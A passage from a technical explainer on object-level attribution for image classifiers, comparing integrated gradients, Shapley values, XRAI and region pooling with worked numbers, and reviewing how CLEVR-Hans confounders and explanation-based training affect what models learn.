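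The baseline can instead represent ignorance, with a value of 1/2 for each of the two sizes and 1/3 for each of the three shapes. For the conjunction, integrated gradients then assign 0.151 and 0.157 to the two size facts and 0.216 and 0.219 to the two shape facts. These add up to 0.743 because the score at this baseline is 0.028. All four facts were equal with the zero baseline, but the shape facts now rank higher because their values start lower and so rise further.

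The zero baseline divides the credit for the whole score, while the ignorance baseline divides the credit for what the picture adds to a guess made without it. The zero baseline is better for finding which object drove the decision, since an absent object has no properties to guess. But anyone who publishes fact-level scores needs to state the baseline, or readers may attribute the gap between the size and shape scores to the rule.

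A related choice is whether the baseline zeroes the `in` facts. If it does, six facts share the score and each gets 0.128. The cube and the cylinder still get half each, because each has three of the six facts. But this choice changes the division between objects when a rule requires different numbers of properties for different objects.

Integrated gradients, unlike raw gradients, do not depend on the units of the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list this among the properties that distinguish the method. For example, converting a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves its attribution unchanged, as long as the baseline is converted too. Raw gradients' dependence on units made it hard to compare positions with velocities in the game-playing network of Delfosse and colleagues.

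### Maximum or sum

The rule "a small metal cube and a small sphere" shows how much the pooling of facts matters. It requires three properties of the cube and two of the sphere. If all five facts have a value of 0.95 and the `in` facts stay at 1, the score is 0.774. The object scores are then:

| Attribution | Largest fact: cube, sphere | Sum of facts: cube, sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.815, 0.815 | 2.44, 1.63 |
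| Gradient times input | 0.774, 0.774 | 2.32, 1.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.155, 0.155 | 0.464, 0.310 |

With the sum, all three attributions give the cube 3/5 of the total and the sphere 2/5. But both objects are equally necessary, since removing either makes the rule fail. The cube gets a larger share only because the rule describes it in more detail.

The division also depends on which facts the programmer defines. If the programmer had defined one fact for "small and metal" instead of two separate facts, the cube and the sphere would have two facts each and tie, although the classifier would accept the same pictures. Summed scores measure how much of the rule's description concerns an object, which is a good reason not to read them as a measure of the object's importance.

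Taking the maximum avoids this problem but loses completeness. With integrated gradients, the two largest facts add up to 0.310, and the other 0.464 is left out of the heatmap.

The same choice arises on a smaller scale in pixel methods, because each pixel has three color channels. Wang and colleagues describe an early gradient method that takes the largest absolute value among the channels, while *Gradients of Counterfactuals* adds the absolute values. Adding them doesn't favor any pixel, because every pixel has the same number of channels. Rules vary in length, so adding can favor the longer ones.

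### Treating each object as one player

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, can divide the score among objects directly. Imagine adding the objects to an empty scene one at a time, in every possible order. An object's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it arrives. For a set $N$ of $n$ objects,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big].$$

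$V(S)$ is the score with only the objects in $S$ present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those objects come before object $i$. In a program, setting all facts about the absent objects to zero gives $V(S)$.

The score is zero until both the small metal cube and the small sphere are present. Adding the later of the two raises it to 0.774. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets 0.387. Any other object gets zero, provided that it can't replace either one. This matches the intuition that equally necessary objects should get equal credit, and the values still add up to the score.

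The two objects get equal shares only if whole objects are the players and each is switched fully on or off. If the individual facts were the players, each would get a fifth of the score, and the cube's would again add up to 3/5. Integrated gradients can instead use one dial per object, with $t_1$ scaling all of the cube's facts and $t_2$ all of the sphere's. The score is then $0.774\,t_1^3 t_2^2$, and the cube again gets 3/5 by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula for powers. The powers don't affect the Shapley value because it uses only dial settings of 0 and 1.

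Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can differ even more when a reasoning module uses another formula for "and", such as the minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

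Some fuzzy-logic systems use the minimum for "and". In the cube-and-cylinder scene, such a system would give a score of 0.90, the value of the cube's shape. The cube's shape also has the smallest value at every point on the line from zero, so integrated gradients would assign the entire score to the cube and none to the cylinder. This is a poor account of which objects drove the decision, because the class also requires the cylinder. With objects as players, the Shapley value would give each object 0.45.

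Sundararajan and colleagues also objected to the amount of computation Shapley values require. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which can be ordered in an enormous number of ways. This objection is much weaker for objects, because ten objects have only 1,024 subsets, which NEUMANN could process in six batches of up to 200. Sundararajan and colleagues also worried that mixing real inputs with baseline values could create combinations unlike anything in training. Removing some objects usually still leaves a reasonable scene, although a neural reasoning module may behave oddly on an empty table.

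The analyst must still choose how to represent an absent object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the definition of $V$ is often the most consequential decision in a Shapley analysis. Instead of replacing the object with zeros, one could insert objects from other training scenes and average the resulting scores. A replacement might also be a small sphere, which would reduce the credit that the original sphere gets.

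Shapley values also divide credit among substitutes. Suppose a scene holds two large cubes and one large cylinder, and the score depends only on whether the cylinder and at least one cube are present. The cylinder gets 2/3 of the credit and each cube gets 1/6. Removing one object at a time would give both cubes zero credit.

### The thresholded map of Stammer and colleagues

Stammer and colleagues compute integrated gradients for every entry of the object table, discard the negative ones, and show only the masks of objects whose largest attribution reaches a threshold $t$. Writing $k$ for the slot and $j$ for the property, the procedure is

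$$e_{kj} = \max(\mathrm{IG}_{kj}, 0), \qquad E = \sum_{k:\ \max_j e_{kj} \ge t} B_k,$$

where $B_k$ is the mask of slot $k$.

The printed equation differs from this in two ways. It uses $\min(\mathrm{IG}_j, 0)$, which would keep only the negative values, although the text says that this step should leave only positive importance. The resulting map would be blank for any positive threshold. The equation also sums all the entries, although the heatmap formula needs them separately to find each object's largest attribution.

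A fixed threshold works poorly with completeness because each fact in a conjunction of $m$ facts gets $v/m$, so facts in longer rules get a smaller share of the same score. With $t = 0.17$, the cube-and-cylinder scene would show both objects, because each fact gets 0.193. The scene with the small metal cube and the small sphere has a slightly higher score but would show no objects, because each fact gets 0.155. A threshold relative to the largest attribution in the scene would avoid this.

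These numbers come from a logic program, while Stammer and colleagues used a neural reasoning module, which need not divide attribution equally among the facts. But completeness still means that at most five facts can reach a threshold of 0.2 if the score is at most 1, the baseline score is near zero and no attribution is negative.

Their pipeline also rounded shape, size and color to 0 or 1 before passing the table to the reasoning module. Rounding removes the differences in confidence that affect NEUMANN's raw gradients, and with them any sign in the explanation that the perception network's predictions were uncertain.

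### Evidence against the class

Dropping the sign of the attributions doesn't change NEUMANN's heatmaps, because its rules here produce no negative derivatives. It does matter for the models of Stammer and colleagues, which use a neural reasoning module, so their attributions can be negative. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret the sign as showing whether an input raised or lowered the output compared with the baseline.

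Suppose a model has learned to associate gray cubes with the class and now sees a large red cube. Its attributions might be +0.20 for the shape, +0.15 for the size and −0.30 for the color. The methods of pooling give three different impressions:

- The maximum is 0.20, so the cube appears to support the class.
- The sum is 0.05, so the cube appears nearly irrelevant.
- The largest absolute value is 0.30, so the cube appears important, but without any indication that this value counts against the class.

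Keeping two scores per object, one for the positive attributions and one for the negative, would show both effects. Sundararajan and colleagues separate the two for single pixels in photographs of the retina, colouring positive values green and negative ones red. In one photograph, the edges of lesions had positive attributions and their interiors had negative ones. Summing the attributions over a whole lesion would have partly cancelled them out.

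Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also cannot attribute a decision to a property that an object lacks. The red cube's value for "gray" is 0, the same as the baseline, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. The negative attribution for "red" may reveal the missing gray indirectly, but only if the model responds to that entry. A model that only adds points for gray would produce no negative attribution. If a rule required that the scene contain no sphere, and the scene satisfied it, no heatmap of this kind could highlight the reason, because an absent sphere has no mask.

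### Relations that belong to several objects

The attribution of a relation such as `closeby(obj1,obj2)` can be counted in full for each object or split between them. If the attribution is 0.90, counting it in full for both gives scores that add up to 1.80. Splitting it equally gives each object 0.45 and preserves completeness.

The Kandinsky pattern with five objects on a line shows how much this can matter. Shindo and colleagues report a learned rule with three informative statements: two objects have the same shape, the same two have the same color, and all five are on a line. Suppose the scene has exactly five objects, all three statements have a value of 1, and so does the score. Treating these statements as the inputs, integrated gradients assign 1/3 to each. The object scores are then:

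| Method | Each object of the matching pair | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Split each relation equally, then add | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Count each relation fully, then take the maximum | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value with objects as players | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first method makes the matching pair six times as bright as the others, although removing any of the five objects would break the line. As with the metal cube, adding up the facts favors the objects that the rule describes in more detail. The Shapley value needs no special treatment for relations, because removing an object also removes every relation that involves it.

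None of the three methods shows how the objects were related. A heatmap with five equally bright objects fits both "five objects on a line" and "five red objects". Drawing a line between related objects, or stating the relation in text beside the heatmap, would show the relation.

### From scores to brightness

Software often divides a heatmap's values by the largest one before displaying it. This removes differences between methods that affect only the overall scale. In the cube-and-cylinder scene, gradient times input and integrated gradients would produce identical heatmaps, although their fact scores differ by a factor of four.

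Rescaling also hides how large the original scores were. Three objects with scores of 0.0010, 0.0005 and 0 would look the same as three objects with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. A viewer could easily think the brightest object strongly affected the class when nothing in the picture did. Printing the class score and the largest object score next to the heatmap would prevent this mistake.

Negative scores need a different scale. If three objects have scores of 0.6, 0 and −0.2, rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 gives brightness values of 1, 0.25 and 0. The irrelevant object then looks somewhat important, while the object that counted against the class is black. A scale with one color for positive scores, another for negative scores and a neutral shade at zero avoids both errors.

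### When the picture is not in the class

The choice of attribution matters most for a rejected picture. Suppose object 1 is a small cube, so the value of `size(obj1,large)` is 0.02 instead of 0.95, and everything else stays the same. The conjunction drops to 0.016. Its attributions are:

| Fact | Value | Raw gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `size(obj1,large)` | 0.02 | 0.811 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
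| `shape(obj1,cube)` | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| `size(obj2,large)` | 0.98 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| `shape(obj2,cylinder)` | 0.92 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The raw gradient is larger for what is missing, as it was with the flowers in front of the rooster. With the maximum, object 1 is 46 times as bright as object 2. In the full program, the soft disjunction would roughly halve the derivative because the other groundings now have similar values, but object 1 would still be by far the brightest.

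This is the right answer to "Why is this picture not in the class?" or "What would have to change?" The cube is too small, and its size is the one fact to change. The answer also helps check the perception network, because an error in the size would be enough to reverse the decision. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* calls this a local attribution because it describes small changes around the actual input.

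It is the wrong measure of how much evidence for the class the model found. Gradient times input and integrated gradients correctly show that there is almost no score to divide between the objects. But if the software rescales their heatmaps, both objects become fully bright, and the rejected scene looks just like an accepted one.

Even for finding what would have to change, the raw gradient works best when only one property is missing. If object 2 also had a value of 0.02 for "cylinder", the derivatives for both missing properties would be about 0.018, because correcting either one alone would not satisfy the rule.

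## Can it be done when the classifier has no list of objects?

Most image classifiers compute the class directly from the pixels without listing objects, so there are no facts about objects to take gradients with respect to. An object heatmap is still possible. An attribution method assigns a number to every pixel, a separate program divides the image into segments, and pooling the pixel numbers within each segment gives that segment's score. The attributions now describe the whole network, including its perceptual layers, but the outlines come from a program unconnected to the classifier.

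### Why region totals add up

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic argument for pooling. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the class score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

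$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes back 0.4 and 0.2. Because the shares always add up to what the neuron had, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output $R_f$. The total for a region $\mathcal{P}$ is the sum over its pixels, and if every pixel belongs to exactly one region, then

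$$\sum_{\mathcal{P}} R_{\mathcal{P}} = \sum_{\mathcal{P}} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} R_p = \sum_p R_p = R_f.$$

The same argument covers integrated gradients, because they satisfy completeness, but not raw gradients, which have no fixed total. The argument also fails when segments overlap. If a segmentation program returns one mask for a car and another for its wheel, the wheel's pixels count twice.

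This property, called conservation, holds for any partition of the picture, even a checkerboard. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to pool relevance by height on a video game screen. Conservation guarantees that the regions' relevance adds up to the total, but it isn't evidence that the regions correspond to anything the classifier uses.

### How area changes the ranking

NEUMANN's object scores do not depend on how large an object appears, but region totals do. Suppose a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels shows a bird on a lawn, and the pixel attributions for "bird" add up to 0.50:

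| Region | Pixels | Mean per pixel | Sum | Mean relative to whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Bird's head | 400 | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Bird's body | 1,600 | 0.00011 | 0.18 | 11 |
| Sky | 38,176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lawn ranks first by sum, but the head ranks first by mean, at 15 times the lawn's value. *SegNBDT* (2020), which compares saliency maps with labeled regions to explain how a network segments a scene, notes that the road will almost certainly receive the most total saliency.

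The sum also depends on where the segmentation program draws its borders. If the program returns the whole bird as one segment, the bird's total is 0.30 and it ranks above the lawn, although the classifier and the pixel attributions are unchanged. Cutting the lawn into ten equal pieces would reduce each piece's total to 0.02. The mean is less sensitive to such cuts, but it doesn't reflect how much of the score a region accounts for. A speck of 20 pixels at 0.001 each would rank above the bird's head while accounting for only 0.02 of the score.

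The last column of the table gives the measure that Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to the ball, paddle and tunnel in the game Breakout. It is the mean attribution within the object divided by the mean over the whole frame, or equivalently, the object's share of the attribution divided by its share of the area. The lawn has 40% of the attribution and 20% of the area, so its value is 2. A value of 1 means that a region's share of the attribution equals its share of the area.

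Taking absolute values before summing makes the area effect worse. If the lawn's attributions were noise of size 0.00002 with random signs, they would largely cancel and sum to around 0.002, but their absolute values would sum to 0.20.

### XRAI, step by step

The best-known method of this kind is *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), which requires only a differentiable classifier and a way to segment the picture.

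XRAI first segments the image with a standard algorithm that groups neighboring pixels of similar color. A scale parameter controls the size of the segments. XRAI runs the algorithm at six scales (50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1,200), so that the result does not depend on a single setting, and drops segments smaller than 20 pixels. Each run covers the image, so the candidate segments together cover it about six times. XRAI then widens every segment by 5 pixels, because segment borders usually follow edges in the image, and the attributions on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together.

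Next come the pixel attributions, from integrated gradients with two baselines, one black and one white. With only a black baseline, a black pixel would get exactly zero, like any input that equals its baseline. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a black beetle whose bright background received the attribution that its dark body should have had. With brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, the distances from the two baselines satisfy

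$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1,$$

so dark and bright pixels have the same total weight. If one averages the two maps, the attributions add up to the class score minus the average score of the black and white images.

Finally, XRAI grows a mask $M$ from nothing. For each remaining segment $s$, it computes the attribution per pixel that the segment would add,

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)},$$

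where $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment outside the mask. It adds the segment with the largest gain and repeats until the mask fills the image or no segments remain. The order of addition is the ranking of the regions, and a user can stop at, say, the top 5% of the area. Counting only new pixels avoids the double counting that overlapping segments would otherwise cause.

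Suppose the candidates in the example are the head, the whole bird and the lawn. The head comes first, with a gain of 0.0003. The whole bird comes second because it adds 1,600 new pixels with an attribution of 0.18, which is a gain of 0.00011, while the lawn's gain is 0.00002. The two overlapping segments together make up the complete bird.

According to a footnote, the published results come from a variant that uses the union $s \cup M$ in place of $s \setminus M$, so it picks the segment that gives the whole mask the highest density. Kapishnikov and colleagues say that subtraction can work better, and the example suggests why. Once the head is in the mask, adding the rest of the bird gives a density of 0.30 / 2,000 = 0.00015, while adding 100 pixels of empty sky gives 0.12 / 500 = 0.00024. The union rule would add the sky first, because a small irrelevant segment lowers the mask's density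 less than a large relevant one.

### The cat and the dog

Kapishnikov and colleagues explain the advantage of region sums with a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the class "cat", integrated gradients gave both positive and negative values on each animal, but their sum was positive over the box around the cat and negative over the box around the dog. The raw gradients for "cat" marked the outlines of both animals.

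The raw gradient responds to the dog because the softmax makes the class probabilities compete. With two classes and internal class scores $z_{cat}$ and $z_{dog}$, the derivative of the cat's probability with respect to a pixel $x$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_{cat}}{\partial x} = p_{cat}\, p_{dog} \left(\frac{\partial z_{cat}}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_{dog}}{\partial x}\right).$$

A pixel that affects only the dog's score still has a nonzero derivative. The sign of the derivative does not show whether the pixel is evidence for or against the cat, because the derivative measures the effect of brightening the pixel. Brightening a dark patch of the cat's fur might lower the cat's score, even though the dark fur is evidence for a cat. Facts do not have this problem, because raising the value of `shape(obj1,cube)` always means more support for a cube.

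Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the expected sums by adding the animals to an empty image. The cat raises the output from near 0 to 1.0, and the dog then lowers it to 0.6, a change of −0.4. They attribute this to completeness, but completeness fixes only the total over the whole image. Integrated gradients fade both animals in together, so the split can differ. A simple model shows how. Let $c$ and $d$ run from 0 to 1 as the cat and the dog appear, and let the output be $c\,(1 - 0.4d)$, which matches the three values above. Integrated gradients then assign

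$$\int_0^1 (1 - 0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.8 \quad \text{to the cat and} \quad \int_0^1 (-0.4\alpha)\, d\alpha = -0.2 \quad \text{to the dog.}$$

The signs agree with the story, the total is still 0.6, and the dog's score is half of what adding it last would suggest.

### What XRAI's results show

To compare methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues began with a blurred photograph and sharpened the regions that each method ranked highest. They measured how quickly the classifier recovered, either by its accuracy or by the probability of the original class. The horizontal axis was the amount of information in the partly sharpened image, which they estimated from its compressed file size. A larger area under the curve is better:

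| Method | ResNet-50, probability | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, probability | Inception, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
| Raw gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

ResNet-50 and Inception are two standard image classifiers. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map by weighting a late layer of the network with its gradients, without using segments. Grad-CAM does slightly better than XRAI in the first column and worse by at most 0.017 in the others, so the paper's claim that XRAI outperforms all other methods is a little too strong.

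Pooling made the larger difference. XRAI beats the pixel attributions it starts from by 0.09 to 0.17. Some of this gain may come from the way the test works. Grainy maps score worse because they leave scattered sharp pixels in a blurred photograph, which are hard to compress.

XRAI has a clearer lead over Grad-CAM in matching the true outlines of objects. On a set of segmented ImageNet photographs, its area under the ROC curve was 0.836 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for the unpooled attributions. These scores are weak evidence about the classifier, because finding the edges in a picture helps with this task whatever the classifier does. In pictures with several objects, Grad-CAM tended to highlight the area between them, while XRAI could pick out each one.

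Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, tested the effect of the attributions separately from that of the segments. Their classifier detects whether a patient received a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out in a lung scan, and it was right on 99.4% of test slices. They kept XRAI's segments but swapped in other pixel attributions. They compared the top regions with areas that an expert had marked on 290 slices, using the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match. With absolute values, the best results were 0.64 for integrated gradients with two baselines, 0.55 for the raw gradient and 0.09 for random numbers. The segments alone do not produce a plausible map, but the raw gradient, the crudest of the real attributions, comes fairly close to the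 best.

Their results weaken the cat-and-dog argument, which depends on the sign of the attributions. Keeping the signs lowered the overlap for integrated gradients with a black baseline from 0.63 to 0.36. When Brocki and colleagues masked the pixels with the most negative values, the classifier's accuracy dropped quickly, so those pixels had supported the correct answer. They cite earlier work that found the sign reliable for a simple classifier of handwritten digits but unreliable for a larger network trained on photographs. Averaging over a segment can also cancel real positive and negative scores. A region's negative total therefore needs to be checked by removing the region before it is treated as evidence against the class.

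### Organs in three-dimensional scans

Pooling becomes more useful as the number of inputs grows. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a network that labels 16 anatomical structures in chest scans. A scan can have 512 × 512 × 512 voxels (3D pixels). With 17 labels, including the background, such a scan has on the order of a billion attributions, far too many to look at.

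The network is not a classifier of whole images, so it has no single class score to differentiate. Chrabaszcz and colleagues make one by adding up the network's scores for an organ over all the voxels that it assigned to that organ. They then compute an attribution for every input voxel and pool over the labeled organs. The importance of organ $b$ for the segmentation of organ $a$ is

$$e_{b \to a} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} |e_{a,i}|}{\sum_i |e_{a,i}|},$$

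where $e_{a,i}$ is the attribution of voxel $i$ for organ $a$. The result is a table of 17 × 17 shares for each scan, which they average over many scans.

They tested several pixel methods and chose SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the scan. On the public scans, its correlation with the effect of removing voxels was 0.33. The raw gradient had the highest correlation, 0.38, but changed a great deal when they added slight noise to the input. Integrated gradients were steadier than the raw gradient, but their correlation was 0.21. SmoothGrad took about 209 seconds per explanation, compared with 857 for a Shapley-based method that switched whole organs on and off.

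The shares fit anatomy in several places. The network relied mostly on the ribs themselves to segment the ribs, while its segmentation of the pulmonary vein depended heavily on the surrounding heart and lungs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also searched the tables for unusual patients. For the lower right lung, the scans with the most unusual shares showed severe changes in or near that lung. On the public test scans, segmentation accuracy correlated with how unusual a patient's shares were. The shares can therefore flag a doubtful result when no correct segmentation is available for comparison.

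The formula takes absolute values and does not correct for volume, so it has both weaknesses from the lawn example. An organ that fills 20% of the scan would get 20% of the attribution even if the network responded equally to every voxel. Dividing each organ's share of the attribution by its share of the volume would make organs of different sizes comparable. The network also produces the organ masks itself, so wherever it mislabels tissue, the explanation assigns attribution to the wrong organ.

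### Masks from general-purpose segmentation models

XRAI's color-based segments have no names, and a single object may consist of dozens of them. Newer models can outline almost any object, and some accept a name as a prompt. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses one such model, DINO-X, to compute the mean attribution of named parts such as "eyes" or "mane". Because the parts have names, their attributions can be averaged over many pictures, even when a part appears in a different place each time.

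In one experiment, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. The watermark's high rank in the pooled attributions became clear once about 15% of the zebra pictures carried it, whereas test accuracy stayed fairly stable until after 25%, so the attributions could reveal the problem earlier. But "watermark" was one of the twelve names they had given the segmentation model to look for. A shortcut missing from that list would have had no row in the table. In their default summary, a part that the segmentation model fails to detect also ranks last for that picture, which moves easily detected parts up the ranking.

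In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of segmentation model matters. Their classifier decides whether a street photograph comes from France, India or Japan. They scored each segment by the geometric mean of three numbers: the fraction of the segment that overlaps the strongest attributions, its mean attribution, and the attribution at its center. Using the center is an odd choice for a curved or ring-shaped object, because its center may lie outside it.

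They compared three versions of Segment Anything, a family of general segmentation models, while keeping the classifier and the attribution method fixed. SAM2 returned few segments, and covering them reduced the classifier's accuracy much less. SAM3, prompted with about 200 concepts from a guide to a geography game, returned many more segments and did better. Segments from all versions beat random crops of similar size, so the attributions carried information. But some segments were only parts of objects or shapeless patches, and a reader who saw results from only one version could mistake the limits of the segmentation for facts about the classifier. *Less is More* (2025), which searches for small sets of informative regions, also changed only the segments and found that masks that followed object boundaries helped, while oversized ones delayed recognition.

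*STAR* (2026) uses a region share to study a robot controller. It reduces the robot's next movements to one number, differentiates that number with respect to the camera image, and divides the gradient magnitude on the task object by the total over the image. A change to the controller's later layers raised this share in all five groups of test tasks. But the robot's success rate rose in two groups and fell in three, so a larger share of the gradient on the right object evidently doesn't guarantee a better decision.

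These methods use masks to summarize the attributions. *SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses them to edit the attributions. It takes the strongest points from a bacteria detector's attribution map, uses each as a prompt for SAM3, and keeps only the points whose masks fit the labeled box and contrast well with the surroundings. The cleaned maps follow the outlines of the bacteria closely. However, neither criterion involves the detector's computation, so if the detector had relied on the circuitry visible behind the bacteria, the filter would have removed the evidence of that.

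### What the segments impose

An ordinary classifier does not have to pass its information through a list of objects, and it may not represent objects at all. Suppose a classifier separates day from night by the average brightness of the picture. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every pixel an attribution proportional to its brightness. If the picture shows a white van on a gray road, the van's mask has the highest mean attribution, and a heatmap pooled over the masks shows a sharply outlined van, even though the classifier uses only average brightness.

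The attribution is correct, since the van did make the picture brighter. But the classifier would give the same answer if someone scattered the van's pixels across the image. A viewer who sees the van's outline will probably conclude that the classifier recognized a van, though the outline comes from the segmentation program. An unpooled map would have been less pleasant to look at but also less misleading, because its values would have followed brightness everywhere.

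Like other pixel heatmaps, a pooled map does not show which property of an object mattered, and a high score may even come from a shadow inside the segment. The map is worse at showing whether a relation between two objects mattered, because their pixels include no separate input for "close to each other".

The pixel version can point to things that the list of facts leaves out. NEUMANN's vocabulary for CLEVR-Hans includes no term for a watermark or a shadow, so no fact about either can receive a gradient. One can therefore use each method to check the other. After the reasoning module has identified `shape(obj1,cube)` as decisive, one could compute pixel attributions for that fact alone and pool them over the object masks. If much of the total fell outside the cube's mask, the perception network would have recognized the cube partly by something else.

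## What have object-level explanations revealed about what models learn?

The clearest findings concern confounders, features that occur with a class in the training data but are not part of its rule. Stammer and colleagues designed the CLEVR-Hans dataset to contain confounders. Its name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

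| Class | Rule | Only in training and validation pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is gray |
| 2 | a small metal cube and a small sphere | the small sphere is metal |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | no confounder |

In the test pictures, the color of the large cube varies at random. A model that has learned "a large gray cube and a large cylinder" for class 1 will get most of the test pictures wrong, even though it gets every training picture right. The validation pictures contain the same confounders as the training pictures, so the gap between validation and test accuracy indicates how much a model relies on these confounders.

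In most earlier datasets of this kind, the confounder was in a different place from the relevant object. Decoy-MNIST, for example, adds colored spots to the corners of pictures of handwritten digits, and a heatmap exposes this shortcut by highlighting the corner. In CLEVR-Hans, the confounder is the gray color of the cube itself.

### What the plain and object-based models learned

Stammer and colleagues compared a plain convolutional network, which classifies directly from the pixels, with their object-based model. They trained each one normally, then again with an added penalty for wrong explanations. The accuracies are percentages, averaged over five runs:

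| Model | Validation (confounded) | Test (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.55 | 70.34 |
| Plain network, heatmaps corrected | 99.69 | 70.77 |
| Object-based model | 98.55 | 81.71 |
| Object-based model, fact scores corrected | 100.00 | 91.31 |

The plain network's errors were almost all in class 1. In Stammer and colleagues' breakdown by class, it recognized 12% of the class 1 test pictures and put 71% of them in class 2. It recognized 97% of the pictures in class 2 and 100% in class 3. The gray cube therefore explains nearly the whole gap, and the metal sphere barely reduced accuracy.

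The object-based model did better but still recognized only 53% of class 1 on average. A list of objects does not by itself prevent a model from relying on color, because "gray" is one of the list's entries and fits the training data perfectly. The list does make the error visible, since integrated gradients for the individual facts showed that the model was using the cube's color.

### Training on explanations

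To correct the models, Stammer and colleagues added a term to the training loss that compares each explanation with the right one:

$$L_{expl} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\,(A_{id} - \hat e_{id})^2.$$

Here $\hat e_{id}$ is the attribution of input $d$ in picture $i$, and $A_{id}$ is 1 if that input should matter and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. For the plain network, $\hat e$ is a Grad-CAM heatmap and $A$ is a mask of the relevant objects. For the object-based model, $\hat e$ holds the integrated gradients of the table entries and $A$ marks the properties in the true class rule. Both kinds of feedback came from a simulated user who knew the right answer for every training picture, which is more help than a real user would usually give.

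After the correction, the plain network's heatmaps clearly highlighted the relevant objects, but its test accuracy rose by less than half a point, and it still recognized only 12% of class 1. The penalty pushed the network to rely on the cube, which it could do while still using the cube's color. The object-based model gained almost ten points because its feedback could separate the cube's shape and size from its color.

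Correcting heatmaps helped more on CLEVR-Hans7, a larger version with seven classes that includes rules about position and number. The same correction raised the plain network's test accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%, and its accuracy on class 1 from 43% to 73%. The object-based model's accuracy rose from 90.97% to 94.96%. Stammer and colleagues suggest that color is a weaker clue in this version because more pictures from other classes contain a large gray cube. That may also be why directing the network to the right object helped more.

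Stammer and colleagues also measured how far the object-based model's explanations were from the true rule. In the three-class version, the total error per test picture fell from 4.99 to 1.37. The training penalized a similar quantity, so some improvement was to be expected, and the rise in test accuracy is better evidence that the model had changed. In CLEVR-Hans7, the error fell by only 29% for each of the two classes that require counting, compared with 54% overall. They suspect that the Set Transformer is bad at counting.

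The corrected model's remaining errors came mostly from perception. When the reasoning module received the true object table, it reached nearly perfect test accuracy.

### A single rule against gray

Marking the right explanation for every picture is tedious. With named facts, a user can instead give one instruction for all pictures, such as "gray must never matter". Stammer and colleagues implemented this with a penalty on the input gradient:

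$$L_{gray} = \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{d}\left(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat z_{id}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{ik}\right)^2.$$

This time $A_{id}$ is 1 for the entries that stand for "gray" and 0 for all others. $\hat z_{id}$ is the value of the entry and $\hat y_{ik}$ is the score of class $k$. The penalty grows when a small change in "gray" would change the sum of the log scores.

Accuracy on class 1 rose from 52.98% to 83.59%, but accuracy over all classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%, which Stammer and colleagues call a minor advantage. They do not discuss the drop in accuracy on the other two classes. The three classes count equally, so the gain in class 1 alone would have raised overall accuracy by about ten points. It rose by only 1.6, so average accuracy on classes 2 and 3 must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Overall accuracy also varied considerably between runs, with a standard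 deviation of 6.5 points. The rule largely fixed the error it targeted, but there is little evidence that it improved the model overall.

### Why an object heatmap does not show the gray

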